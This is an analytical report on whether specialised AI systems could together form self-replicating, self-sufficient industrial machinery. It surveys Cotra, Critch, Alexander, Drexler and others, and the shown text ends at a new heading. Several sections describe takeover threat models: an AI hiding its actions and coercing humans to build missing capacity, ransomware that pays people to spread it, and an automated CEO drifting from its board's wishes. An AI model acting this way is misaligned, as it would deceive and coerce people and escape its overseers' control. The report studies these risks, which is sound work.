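# Whether narrow AI components can combine into self-replicating machinery

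## The question and the terms it depends on

A self-replicating machine is a machine that builds a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the theory of such machines a rigorous basis in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and engineers have since designed many and built a few simple ones. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently claimed that self-replication does not require one very capable machine, because many specialised AI systems, each running one step of production, could together form machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people. Whether this is possible depends partly on what AI can do and, to a surprising extent, on how factories work.

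An industrial system might consist of five plants, each run by its own AI system. A mine digs iron ore, copper ore and quartz, and a smelter turns these into metal and silicon. A machine shop cuts the metal into gears, housings and motor parts, a chip plant makes processors from the silicon, and an assembly hall builds these parts into excavators, furnaces, lathes and robots. None of the five can copy itself. The chip plant makes only chips, but it consists mostly of other things, such as pumps, pipes, lenses and a very clean building. The mine can't make a tooth for its own excavator, but the machine shop can, using steel that the smelter made from the mine's ore. So the five together could conceivably build a second five. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin (2020) ask more generally whether many different machines could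 "collectively build a copy of every machine in the group". They expect major engineering difficulties but see no obvious reason why it could not work in theory.

For five plants to become ten, everything in the new plants must come from the existing ones or out of the ground, including the rubber in the conveyor belts, the oil in the gearboxes and the light-sensitive coatings in the chip plant. If the machine shop cannot grind the chip plant's lenses, the system needs a sixth plant that can, and it must be able to make that plant's equipment too. The system must also do the work between the plants, such as hauling ore, levelling the second site, pulling cable and freeing jammed feeders. Copying the AI software takes almost no resources, but the plants must still make the chips to run it. If the plants last twenty years and need thirty to build their successors, they will wear out before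 the successors are finished. The second five plants must also be able to build another five, or the process ends at ten.

### Narrow, general and the ground between

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a large international group of experts, defines narrow AI in the usual way, as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can perform a variety of tasks. The report uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) only for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks exclude physical work, so an AI system could meet that definition of AGI and have no means of changing a bearing.

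Slightly different definitions work better for questions about production. A narrow AI system is competent at one kind of task or in one domain, while a general AI system is competent across most kinds of task. A module is one specialised AI system, along with any machines it controls, considered as part of something larger. Each of the five plants is a module.

It is unclear whether the system that runs the chip plant counts as narrow. It works in one domain, but running a chip plant means inspecting wafers, scheduling a long sequence of process steps, predicting which pump will fail and deciding what to do when two fail together, and one could fairly call that a dozen kinds of task. Counting tasks does not settle the question, as the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity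 to achieve goals in environments by using information, and generality as the breadth of those goals and environments. Because there is no natural list of all possible goals, or natural way to weigh one against another, they find "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". Some systems are still clearly narrow. A self-driving car cannot submit a chess move, even with the board in full view of its cameras, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

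Philosophers disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be for it to count as "general". In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that existing language models are already generally intelligent, while granting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. In the discussion under Daily Nous' report *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), Daniel Story observed that the four define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then dismiss as human-centred bias the demand that such a system handle a body. Handling a body is a large part of mining, smelting and assembly, even if it may be a side issue for a theory of mind.

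The leading AI models of 2026 are broad. A single model can write software, hold a conversation and answer questions about history. Robotics has begun to use broad models too. Bengio and colleagues call these vision-language-action models, and they take in images and written instructions and return motor commands. Anyone automating five plants today would probably use broad models for some of the work.

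The question therefore has two readings. On the strict reading, every module is narrow, and so is whatever coordinates them, so no component at any level is competent across most kinds of task. On the loose reading, a general model plans, schedules and troubleshoots, and specialised tools and machines do the rest. Evidence for the loose reading is not evidence for the strict one, so each needs its own answer. This report uses "general" to describe a single AI system, never the collection. Otherwise, any set of modules able to run a whole economy could be called a general AI, which would make the strict reading false by definition.

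The difference between the readings shows up in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper and more durable than humanoid ones, with a person alongside to carry the parts over or repair the robot when it breaks. He thinks this will lead to automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hiring someone for the rest. Cotra thinks specialised machines may take over a good share of the work, but that mining, power construction, maintenance and the unexpected problems they bring will require general-purpose robots. Although they disagree about a great deal, including the date, neither describes narrow machines finishing the job alone, which is what the strict reading requires.

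### What it is that replicates

People use "self-replicating" for at least three different things, and evidence about one says little about the others.

A program replicates when it causes a second copy of itself to run. It needs a computer that somebody else has built. A population of AI programs can grow for a while on existing hardware, for instance by compressing the models so that more copies fit. But Cotra points out in a January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI that such gains run out, and that further growth takes more chips, buildings and power.

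A machine or factory replicates when it builds another machine or factory of its kind. How hard this is depends on what it starts from. The roboticists Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian, whose work Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, require only that a robot assemble an exact, functional copy of itself from passive components, so a robot that snaps together ready-made motors and circuit boards can qualify. Taylor and Dorin require much more, since their self-reproducing machine, or manufacturing plant, must also collect and process the raw materials. Suthakorn's category of indirect replication fits the five plants rather well. In this category, the original robots cannot copy themselves, but they can build a factory of automated workcells that makes the copies.

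An industrial system replicates when it reproduces its own capital, meaning the mines, furnaces, machine tools, power stations and roads that production uses up. No individual machine has to copy anything. For AI on present hardware, Cotra traces the chain from high-purity quartz mines to silicon wafers, from wafers through lithography machines to chips, and on to the buildings that house the chips and the power stations that supply them. The five plants are a simplified example of such a system. The claim about narrow AI components concerns this kind of replication, which is different from a program copying itself to another server, as some reports describe.

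Strictly speaking, Taylor and Dorin write, nothing reproduces *itself*; a structure and a suitable environment together produce the copy. A program's environment is a working computer, a simple robot's is a tray of parts, and an industrial system's is ore, sunlight and level ground. A claim of self-replication means little without a list of what the environment supplies. Some authors reserve "self-replication" for exact copies and use "self-reproduction" where offspring differ from their parents, a usage that *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics* takes from the computer scientist Moshe Sipper. Factories are never exactly alike, so a broader definition is more useful for industry. Under that definition, a system self-replicates when it produces another system of the same kind that can also replicate.

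Self-replication is easy to confuse with self-sufficiency, which is a system's ability to operate, repair and replace all its parts without human work. A self-sufficient system could replace each worn-out furnace with one new furnace for ever and never grow. A program can also copy itself a million times without being self-sufficient, if people run every power station it depends on. Cotra uses the word more strictly. Her self-sufficient AI population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her definition also depends on what people have actually put AI in charge of, so if AI could run the power stations but people still do, the AI population is not yet self-sufficient.

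Self-improvement is also distinct from self-replication. An AI system can find a better way to train its successor without building a new factory, and a factory could copy itself repeatedly without getting any better. Mass production doesn't require self-replication either. Taylor and Dorin remark that machines have probably made every component of an ordinary toaster, and that nobody finds this strange. But the toaster factory doesn't make its own presses and conveyor belts, which come from other firms, and people work at many points in the process.

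### The five steps

The full claim, from specialised AI systems to self-reproducing machinery that gets better at reproducing, needs five things to hold.

1. **Composition:** specialised systems together cover a range of tasks that none of them covers alone.
2. **Closure:** the system makes all its own parts, tools and materials from inputs found in its surroundings.
3. **Full automation:** no link in the production chain needs a person.
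4. **Net growth:** the system builds new capacity faster than the old wears out.
5. **Accumulation:** changes that help the system reproduce persist, and later changes build on them, by design or by selection.

A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The world economy already has closure, since it makes all its own equipment, but it has billions of people in it. A factory that runs overnight without workers has automated one link in production and is nowhere near closure. Some worries also don't require all five conditions. Machinery that met the first three and made only enough to offset its own wear would already do without people, even if it never grew or evolved. Designers' intentions differ most on accumulation. Taylor and Dorin report that engineers who want replicators for manufacturing usually see evolution in their machines as a danger and try to prevent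 it, while researchers in artificial life are trying to produce it.

### Why dependence on people matters

People can stop an AI system that depends on their labour by withdrawing it. If technicians stay away from the chip plants and line crews stop repairing the grid, the hardware eventually fails, however capable the software is. This is why the question matters in arguments about catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or changes to the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four things the AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. His team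 concluded that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The AI would need the last because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Cotra makes a similar point, that an AI population that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

How much protection this gives depends on how many people the machinery needs. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce some of them into building what was missing. In her debate with Lee, she guesses that the present AI population would need tens of millions of people. Nobody could quietly coerce that many, and Lee adds that they would have to be in the right places. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work a robot cannot. If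 the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. The safeguard could therefore weaken long before anyone built machinery that needed no people.

The strict reading also affects what experts watch for, because much current AI safety work leaves out narrow systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes them, giving self-driving cars as its example. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Under that definition, a set of purely narrow modules that kept itself going without people would not count as a loss of control.

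## The arguments that combined AI systems could come to reproduce themselves

In the main arguments for this possibility, firms create a self-replicating system without anyone setting out to build one. Companies automate one job after another because it saves money, the automated companies buy from and sell to each other, and eventually people are no longer involved. The writers disagree about who would own the result and how bad it would be. They all spend more effort explaining why firms would want to automate than examining whether machines could make all the parts.

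### Replacing workers link by link

Remmelt Ellen (2023) gives the most direct version of the argument in *The Control Problem*. Ellen, who publishes under his first name, wrote it with advice from his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry. Landry had explained his views that March in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*).

Remmelt describes a corporation as already being an artificial body, with people among its working parts. Firms have begun to replace these people with AI in design work, financial trading, docks, factories and chip design. He expects this to continue because electric motors outperform soft limbs, computers exchange information faster and more exactly than people do, and copying a trained program takes moments while raising a person takes decades. The machinery costs more at first, but people are paying that cost themselves as they race to build it.

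Landry has sketched an order in which this could happen. Customer service is automated first, because it is expensive and nobody likes dealing with abusive customers. Marketing and sales follow, then the engineers who built the automation, then the executives. Venture capitalists are left owning companies that run themselves, and eventually they let software choose the new businesses too. Every job in this sequence is office work, although self-sufficiency would depend on physical work such as mining, electrical work and pipefitting.

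Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems on standardised hardware can do a growing share of physical and mental work more cheaply than people.
2. Firms compete, so they replace people with these systems one function at a time, including the functions of making and maintaining machinery.
3. Machine parts wear out, so machinery that maintains itself must also produce replacements, which takes mines, chemical plants, chip plants and assembly plants.
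4. The replacement of people continues until some firm or economy needs nobody anywhere in its production and operation.
5. General AI is machinery that is self-sufficient and learns.

Therefore, a fully automated firm or economy would be a general AI, even if nobody had built a generally intelligent machine.

Premise 5 is a choice about how to define general AI, whereas premises 1 to 4 are claims about the world. Most definitions of general AI describe what a system can do. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Cotra quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Remmelt's definition is mainly that the system needs no people to operate, maintain or produce its parts. The system must also learn, by adjusting its own code to improve outcomes in several domains, and consist of standardised artificial components. Cotra mentions that Vitalik Buterin,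 a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has proposed a working definition of AGI much like her own idea of self-sufficient AI. She gives self-sufficiency a separate name and tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks people are tempted to water down.

Remmelt's definition cannot show that such machinery is possible. Replacing the term with its definition reduces the conclusion to little more than the claim that an economy that needs no people would be machinery that needs no people. Calling the result general AI rules out the strict reading by wording alone and provides no engineering information about mines or chip plants.

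Remmelt's definition also classifies some cases oddly. An AI system that did most paid work better than people, while people kept its power stations running, would be general under OpenAI's definition but not under his. Five automated plants that built another five from fixed programs would be self-sufficient. They would not meet his full definition because they would not learn, though they would fit his shorter statement that any economy automated along its whole chain "would in fact be general AI".

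His reason for writing "machinery" instead of "machine" is stronger. Hardware parts are interchangeable and software can run in many places at once, so there is no stable way to tell where one AI system ends and the next begins. This boundary hardly matters to the question of whether the machinery depends on people, because a line crew can cut the power to a mine and a chip plant whether they are one system or two.

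Neither writer claims that narrow systems could run an economy while staying narrow. In the Jim Rutt interview, Landry's examples of narrow AI are a medical adviser and a robot that works on one factory floor. He thinks that planning for a business or a war takes general AI, because so many different things interact. He considered GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that day, to be general in the limited sense that it connects several domains. Remmelt puts it somewhere between narrow and general. Landry regards narrow AI as a danger to civilisation but not to the survival of humanity. He argues that competition will turn narrow AI into general AI, so his argument supports the loose reading, with general systems doing at least the planning.

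The weakest link is between premises 2 and 4. Competition gives a firm a reason to automate a job when a machine costs less than the worker, but it may give no reason to automate the last few jobs in a chain if these are rare, awkward or cheap. Cotra and Lee disagreed on this point in their debate when they discussed chip plants. Lee asked whether a plant would run much faster without its workers, since otherwise the owner saves only their wages. The moderator, Clara Collier, added that many suppliers further upstream may have less incentive to automate than the chip makers do.

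Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows. If other parts of the supply chain lag, she thinks AI companies could take them over. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That seems plausible for an industry that likes new technology and faces little regulation, but it is less obvious for firms that make conveyor belts and furnace linings.

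Remmelt and Landry also expect that, after the people have gone, parts whose side effects help them persist and multiply will become more common over time, whatever anyone intended. They call this substrate-needs convergence. Their argument assumes machinery that can already maintain itself.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in which no single person, company or AI system causes the catastrophe. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if someone wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. A robust agent-agnostic process similarly survives disturbances and does not depend on who carries out which step. His main example is competition to produce more.

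In the first version of the story, software that combines language with planning starts by advising managers and ends by doing nearly all of their work, including settling conflicts among staff. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with each other ever faster and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with little to audit. People get many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are working against human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply too many basic needs to shut down. Eventually farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short.

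Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of dropping out. The story ends the same way each time, which is what he means by a process that doesn't depend on who does what. The production part of the argument has four premises.

1. Firms that automate their decisions can negotiate, design and produce faster than firms that do not.
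2. Competition therefore pushes firms in nearly every industry to automate, whichever jobs go first.
3. Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with each other and with a new kind of precision manufacturer.
4. The precision manufacturers' robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with.

These firms therefore form a "production web" that can run without input from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace the people at most of the firms in the web.

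The list of industries is sensible and includes power supply and construction, which people tend to forget when they picture a self-copying factory. But premise 4 assumes closure in a single sentence. "Almost anything" has to include the robots, the printers, the chips in both and the machines that make the chips. If the robots couldn't make one essential item, the web would have to keep buying it from outside. Also, in the conclusion, people disappear only from *most* of the firms. If one of the remaining firms is the only maker of a vital part, the web still depends on that firm's staff.

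Critch is clearer about the motive for automation, but he assumes that firms respond to it efficiently. One reader who admired the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist, but thought more detailed scenarios could probably answer these objections. The software in the story is also far from narrow, since it manages people, writes code and negotiates contracts. Critch, like Landry, therefore supports only the loose reading.

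A faster version of the story includes explicit self-replication. The main actors are decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that hold money and make contracts without human managers. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they deal with almost every major company. Within six months they have hired mining, construction and robotics companies to build their first facilities, so people and existing industry supply the starting equipment. Early in the second year, three of these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch chose these figures for a story and takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

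Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want), questioned the story's ending in the discussion under the post. He asked why an aligned firm would stop benefiting its shareholders, since it would also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently. He argued that competition can explain why firms produce and reinvest, but not what their owners do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, he said, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to build factories. He concluded that the firms in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way.

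Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a firm very little. He compared an owner who reinvests 95 per cent of income and spends the rest on human needs with an average owner who reinvests 99 per cent. He estimated that the first owner's share of the economy's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the owner keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent, of the original share. The loss is then closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

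Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that even tiny shortfalls can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about an early period in which firms that care only about growth outpace the rest before anyone can negotiate.

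Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be about how much work it takes to check the system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, rules and agreements between companies might keep the system on course. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training, the problem looks much more like an alignment problem. Carl Shulman, also a researcher on AI risk, added that a few governments have the power to stop such a race, and that honest AI advisers would tell them they were about to die. Critch still put the chance of extinction by this route this century at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system.

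Christiano seems right that competition alone doesn't explain why the owners lose everything. But his objection doesn't count against the possibility of a production web, because his aligned firms are fully automated too. Nobody in the exchange asked whether the web could make its own bearings. If Christiano is right, an economy could reproduce itself without human labour and still serve the people who own it, so self-replication and catastrophe need separate arguments.

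### An economy without customers

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar economy five years earlier in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), and Critch credits him with the term. Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then removes these people one at a time. A design algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, a business program replaces the chief executive and an automated fund replaces the shareholders. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies.

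1. Once machines and software do the job well enough, a firm profits by using them in place of its workers, managers and investors.
2. Firms can be each other's customers.
3. A group of firms that supply each other's inputs could go on trading without any human buyer.

Therefore, an automated economy could keep building mines, railways and factories without serving anyone.

For premise 3, Alexander imagines two companies. One takes in steel and makes mining robots, and the other takes in mining robots and makes steel. Each sells for money but will also accept the other's product if the price is low enough. They could keep each other in business and fill the universe with steel and robots.

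The example shows how trade could coordinate machines without a plan, but it leaves out nearly all the physical requirements. A robot made only of steel has no motor, chip or power source. The loop also needs a surplus. If a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and digs enough ore for 8 tonnes before it wears out, each generation of robots is smaller than the last. If it digs enough for 20 tonnes, and nothing else is scarce, the number of robots doubles with each generation. Alexander supposes that the loop is stable. He says that the real economy is vastly more complicated and that he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

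Alexander also gives reasons to doubt this. The first companies must have sold to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human demand. Nobody demands a closed loop, so one would arise only by accident. A rich person could pay for one but would have little reason to. People should also remain the final shareholders, however many automated funds stand in between. His main worry is that errors could add up across many layers. If each of a hundred companies slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the last may be doing something that no person wants. He gives a small real example of an accidental loop, in which two pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

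Those programs could keep raising the price without a human buyer, but people still maintained their servers. An economy could likewise lose its human customers and still stop without human maintenance workers. Conversely, a fully automated industry could go on making cars for human customers. Alexander is mostly concerned with whether people still matter as owners and buyers, whereas self-sufficiency depends on whether people still have to do the work.

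He thinks it more likely that a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around such systems. He would expect the ascended economy if AI became very capable without any sudden leap in intelligence.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes Alexander's scenario in a large table of possible disasters, sorted by how powerful the AI is and whose actions would be to blame. The table lists it as an "ascending non-human economy" under narrow AI, at a level called robotic brains. This level covers systems such as self-driving cars, military drones and home robots with some command of language, which Turchin and Denkenberger thought could appear as early as 2024. They attribute the disaster to the interaction of many agents, as in an arms race.

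A few pages later, Turchin and Denkenberger write that narrow AI systems depend primarily on humans, and that methods for controlling superintelligence would therefore probably not work on them. This is hard to reconcile with an economy of narrow systems that needs no humans. The two claims can both be true if individual systems depend on humans but a large collection of them does not, but Turchin and Denkenberger don't explain how the collection would lose a dependence that every member has. They write only that an automated economy could exist without people or purpose, and that it could gradually push people out of existence.

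They also call this economy of narrow parts a form of superintelligence that market forces create and that has no goals of its own. Remmelt similarly calls an automated economy a general AI. Neither label adds to the case that the parts would work together. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of specialised services at least addresses how narrow systems might combine.

### Which steps have support

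The table compares the four accounts. A step counts as supported if the writers give some reason to expect it, even a weak one.

| Account | What coordinates the parts | Does anyone intend the result? | Steps with a supporting argument | Steps assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt and Landry | Markets at first, later feedback between the machinery and its surroundings | No, firms want cheaper work | Full automation, accumulation | Composition, closure, net growth |
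| Critch | Trade between competing firms | No, and company boards may wish it would stop | Full automation, composition in part, accumulation in part | Closure, net growth |
| Alexander | Prices, in a loop of buyers and sellers | Probably not, though a rich person could pay for it | Full automation | Composition, closure, net growth |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Market forces | No | None beyond Alexander's | Composition, closure, full automation, net growth |

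Critch's argument partly accounts for composition, because trade lets specialised firms combine their work, and partly for accumulation, because competition removes slower producers. Alexander, Turchin and Denkenberger do not need accumulation, because the economy they describe could continue forever without getting better at reproducing.

Closure and net growth appear in the last column every time. Competition can't supply either. Manufacturers may badly want a robot that builds all its own parts, but whether such a robot is possible depends on materials, tolerances and how quickly things wear out. Even the case for full automation is mostly about motive. It gives good reasons to think firms will automate what they can, but much weaker reasons to think they can automate everything.

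The full conclusion needs all five steps. A production web with no module that can repair a high-voltage line needs people to do it, or it will lose power. Like the five plants, it must also make all its own parts and build faster than it wears out. If one firm keeps forty technicians because they are cheaper than robots, those forty may be able to stop the whole web. And a web that copies itself but retains no improvements could fail when the good ore runs out.

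A series of steps like this can be less likely to hold than any single step. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a cheap robot that could do most manual work would help with the first four steps at once.

Some dangerous outcomes require much less than self-replicating machinery. Turchin and Denkenberger describe computer viruses with some narrow AI that spread through power grids, factories and vehicles. Such a virus only has to copy its own code. They think an attack on one kind of system would not cause extinction, but attacks on many kinds at once might. They also imagine ransomware, a program that locks up data and demands payment, growing and improving by using its income to pay people for work it cannot do itself, including spreading it and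 adding new abilities.

The loss of control in Critch's story does not depend on closure. People can't shut the companies down because the companies are well defended and supply people's basic needs, which could be true even while the factories still bought parts from human suppliers. Cotra expects a period in which robots are common and AI systems do most of the research, but people still do odd jobs throughout the chain. She thinks it would be unclear how easily those people could be replaced, so they could not be sure that walking out would stop anything.

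## Whether specialised AI systems add up to broad competence

Composition, the first of the five steps, requires specialised systems to cover together a range of tasks that none of them covers alone. A chess program and a route planner easily do this in a weak sense, as do the hundreds of narrow controllers in an ordinary factory. But production also requires dividing up the work, passing it on in a usable form and noticing when no existing part can do what a situation requires. In most factories people do this. Whether AI systems could do it instead depends more on what connects them than on how many skills they have between them.

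### Services that develop other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gives the best-known account of how specialised systems could together cover every task. He calls it Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that performs a task for someone, such as translating a document, and it needs no aims beyond that task. Developing a new service is also a task, so a service could do that too, and the set of services would not be limited to what its designers had thought of. AI research consists of many smaller tasks, which specialised tools could take over one at a time.

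Suppose the mine among the five plants hits wet clay, and its excavators keep stalling because their controller has only been used on dry ore. A monitoring service detects the fall in output, and a diagnostic service compares the stalled machines with the working ones and identifies the clay as the cause. A development service collects recordings of the stalls and trains a new digging controller in simulation. A testing service tries the controller on one excavator before the others receive it. Together, the services have added a new capability, although no system has rewritten itself and the controller contains nothing about machine learning. Drexler equates general intelligence with this general ability to develop capabilities.

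He expects the range of services to approach completeness without necessarily reaching it. He also argues that broad skills are best built from focused ones. A single general agent would then offer no compelling advantage, because people could get the same results from services while keeping more ways to check them. People would still set the goals, and he thinks asking them for advice will often be effective and take few resources.

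This supports composition, but not on the strict reading, which requires every part to be narrow. Drexler allows for new services that are "both narrow and broad", and for task-focused systems with extensive knowledge of the world. The development service is especially hard to call narrow. It has a single job, but doing it for a mine, a smelter and a chip plant requires working out what is wrong in each and what would count as fixing it. If it can't do this for some new kind of problem, another system has to build a better development service, and that system is hard to call narrow for the same reason.

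### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a related argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they suggest that it may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which meets the definition alone. Current AI systems have uneven skills, and a model that reasons well about doctoral-level problems may make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. If agents fail at different things, a network could cover each agent's gaps with another's strengths.

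A group of specialised agents would achieve broad competence mainly by delegating tasks. Each agent passes a task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no agent is good enough, the agents break the task into smaller ones, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent has a second agent find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator combines the results into a report that, according to Tomašev and colleagues, no agent in the group could have produced alone.

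A coordinating agent like this is called an orchestrator. A network might not need one, because agents could buy skills from each other, much as the firms in Critch's production web coordinate through trade. In either case, the agents need a standard way to find and address each other. Tomašev and colleagues mention the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, and think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains difficult, but it could grow complex very quickly if connecting one comes to take almost no effort. A better orchestrator could also turn existing skills into general competence rather suddenly, even if none of the agents it coordinates improved.

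They expect cost to drive this, since the best models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. That is plausible, but a cheap agent need not be narrow. In their account, much of an agent's specialisation comes from its tools and the control software around a language model, and the model itself may still be broad. In the financial example, the coordinator might well produce the whole report if it had the search tool, the document parser and permission to run code.

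*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (January 2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills approximates the performance of a team of agents, with much less delay and far fewer tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). But the agent's ability to pick the right skill drops off beyond a certain library size, chiefly because some skills resemble each other. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. An industrial system would have many similar skills, such as repairing forty kinds of pump, so it would need good sorting whether one model or a thousand did the repairs.

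Tomašev and colleagues also count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it sets its own objectives but hires people for narrow tasks, including all those that need physical action. They concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. This participation also matters greatly for self-replicating machinery, because a network could qualify in the weaker sense while people mined all its ore and replaced all its bearings.

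### Whether one general system would do better

Specialised systems might cover every task and still lose out to a single general one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares tool AIs, which only compute and advise, with agent AIs, which act on their own and learn how to learn. He argues that agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money, because every problem comes down to learning which actions work.

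This counts against passive systems more than against specialised ones. A furnace controller that experiments with its own settings is an agent, but it is still narrow. Another possible reply is that a large model that only makes predictions might do most of the reasoning, with a small acting part built around it. This reply defends passive systems but not narrow ones, because such a model would probably be broad.

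In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that some jobs, such as running a large company, provide too little training data for a system to learn them by practice. The system would have to apply what it had learned from other tasks, which is what general systems are good at. Building a second chip plant on an unfamiliar site is probably a job of this kind, since there are few examples to learn from and every site is different. Drexler's approach would split the job into pieces with plenty of data, such as scheduling, purchasing and pipe layout. Some of these pieces do seem separable, but somebody has to decide how to split the job and what to do when the pieces conflict, which is much of what the head of a construction project does.

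The forum essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* takes the other side and comes closer than Drexler to the strict reading. It predicts that a thousand different narrow networks would beat one general system at a real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power, because the general system would take longer to train, need more checks and use far more computation for each answer. The essay offers no experiment. Since then, developers have mostly made specialised language systems by adapting a general model to a narrower job, which suggests that breadth helps a system learn even when its final job is narrow. The argument about computation per answer is stronger, because a controller that adjusts a valve a thousand times a second doesn't need a general model's knowledge of history.

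There is also a mathematical reason to expect that dividing a task loses something. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages come from *C*, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

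I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *C*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best possible guess from the full material is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible one from the messages. A summary can omit a relevant detail, and readers can't recover it from the summary alone.

The guarantee holds only for a single agent that makes perfect use of the information it is given. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and once *C* has degraded enough, a team that filters and organises the material may do better. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, using four models from three families. Each team had the same total number of thinking tokens as the single agent. The single agent came first or statistically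 tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

In an industrial system, however, no agent starts with all the information. The mine's vibration readings stay at the mine unless something sends them on, so a general model at headquarters would depend on messages too. The inequality also compares the best possible use of information, whereas a specialised program may get more out of a short summary of a steel sample than a general model gets out of the full laboratory record. The argument is therefore a reason to pass on plenty of detail and to avoid dividing a job that one system can easily do, but it doesn't rule out specialists.

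### Faults that fall between modules

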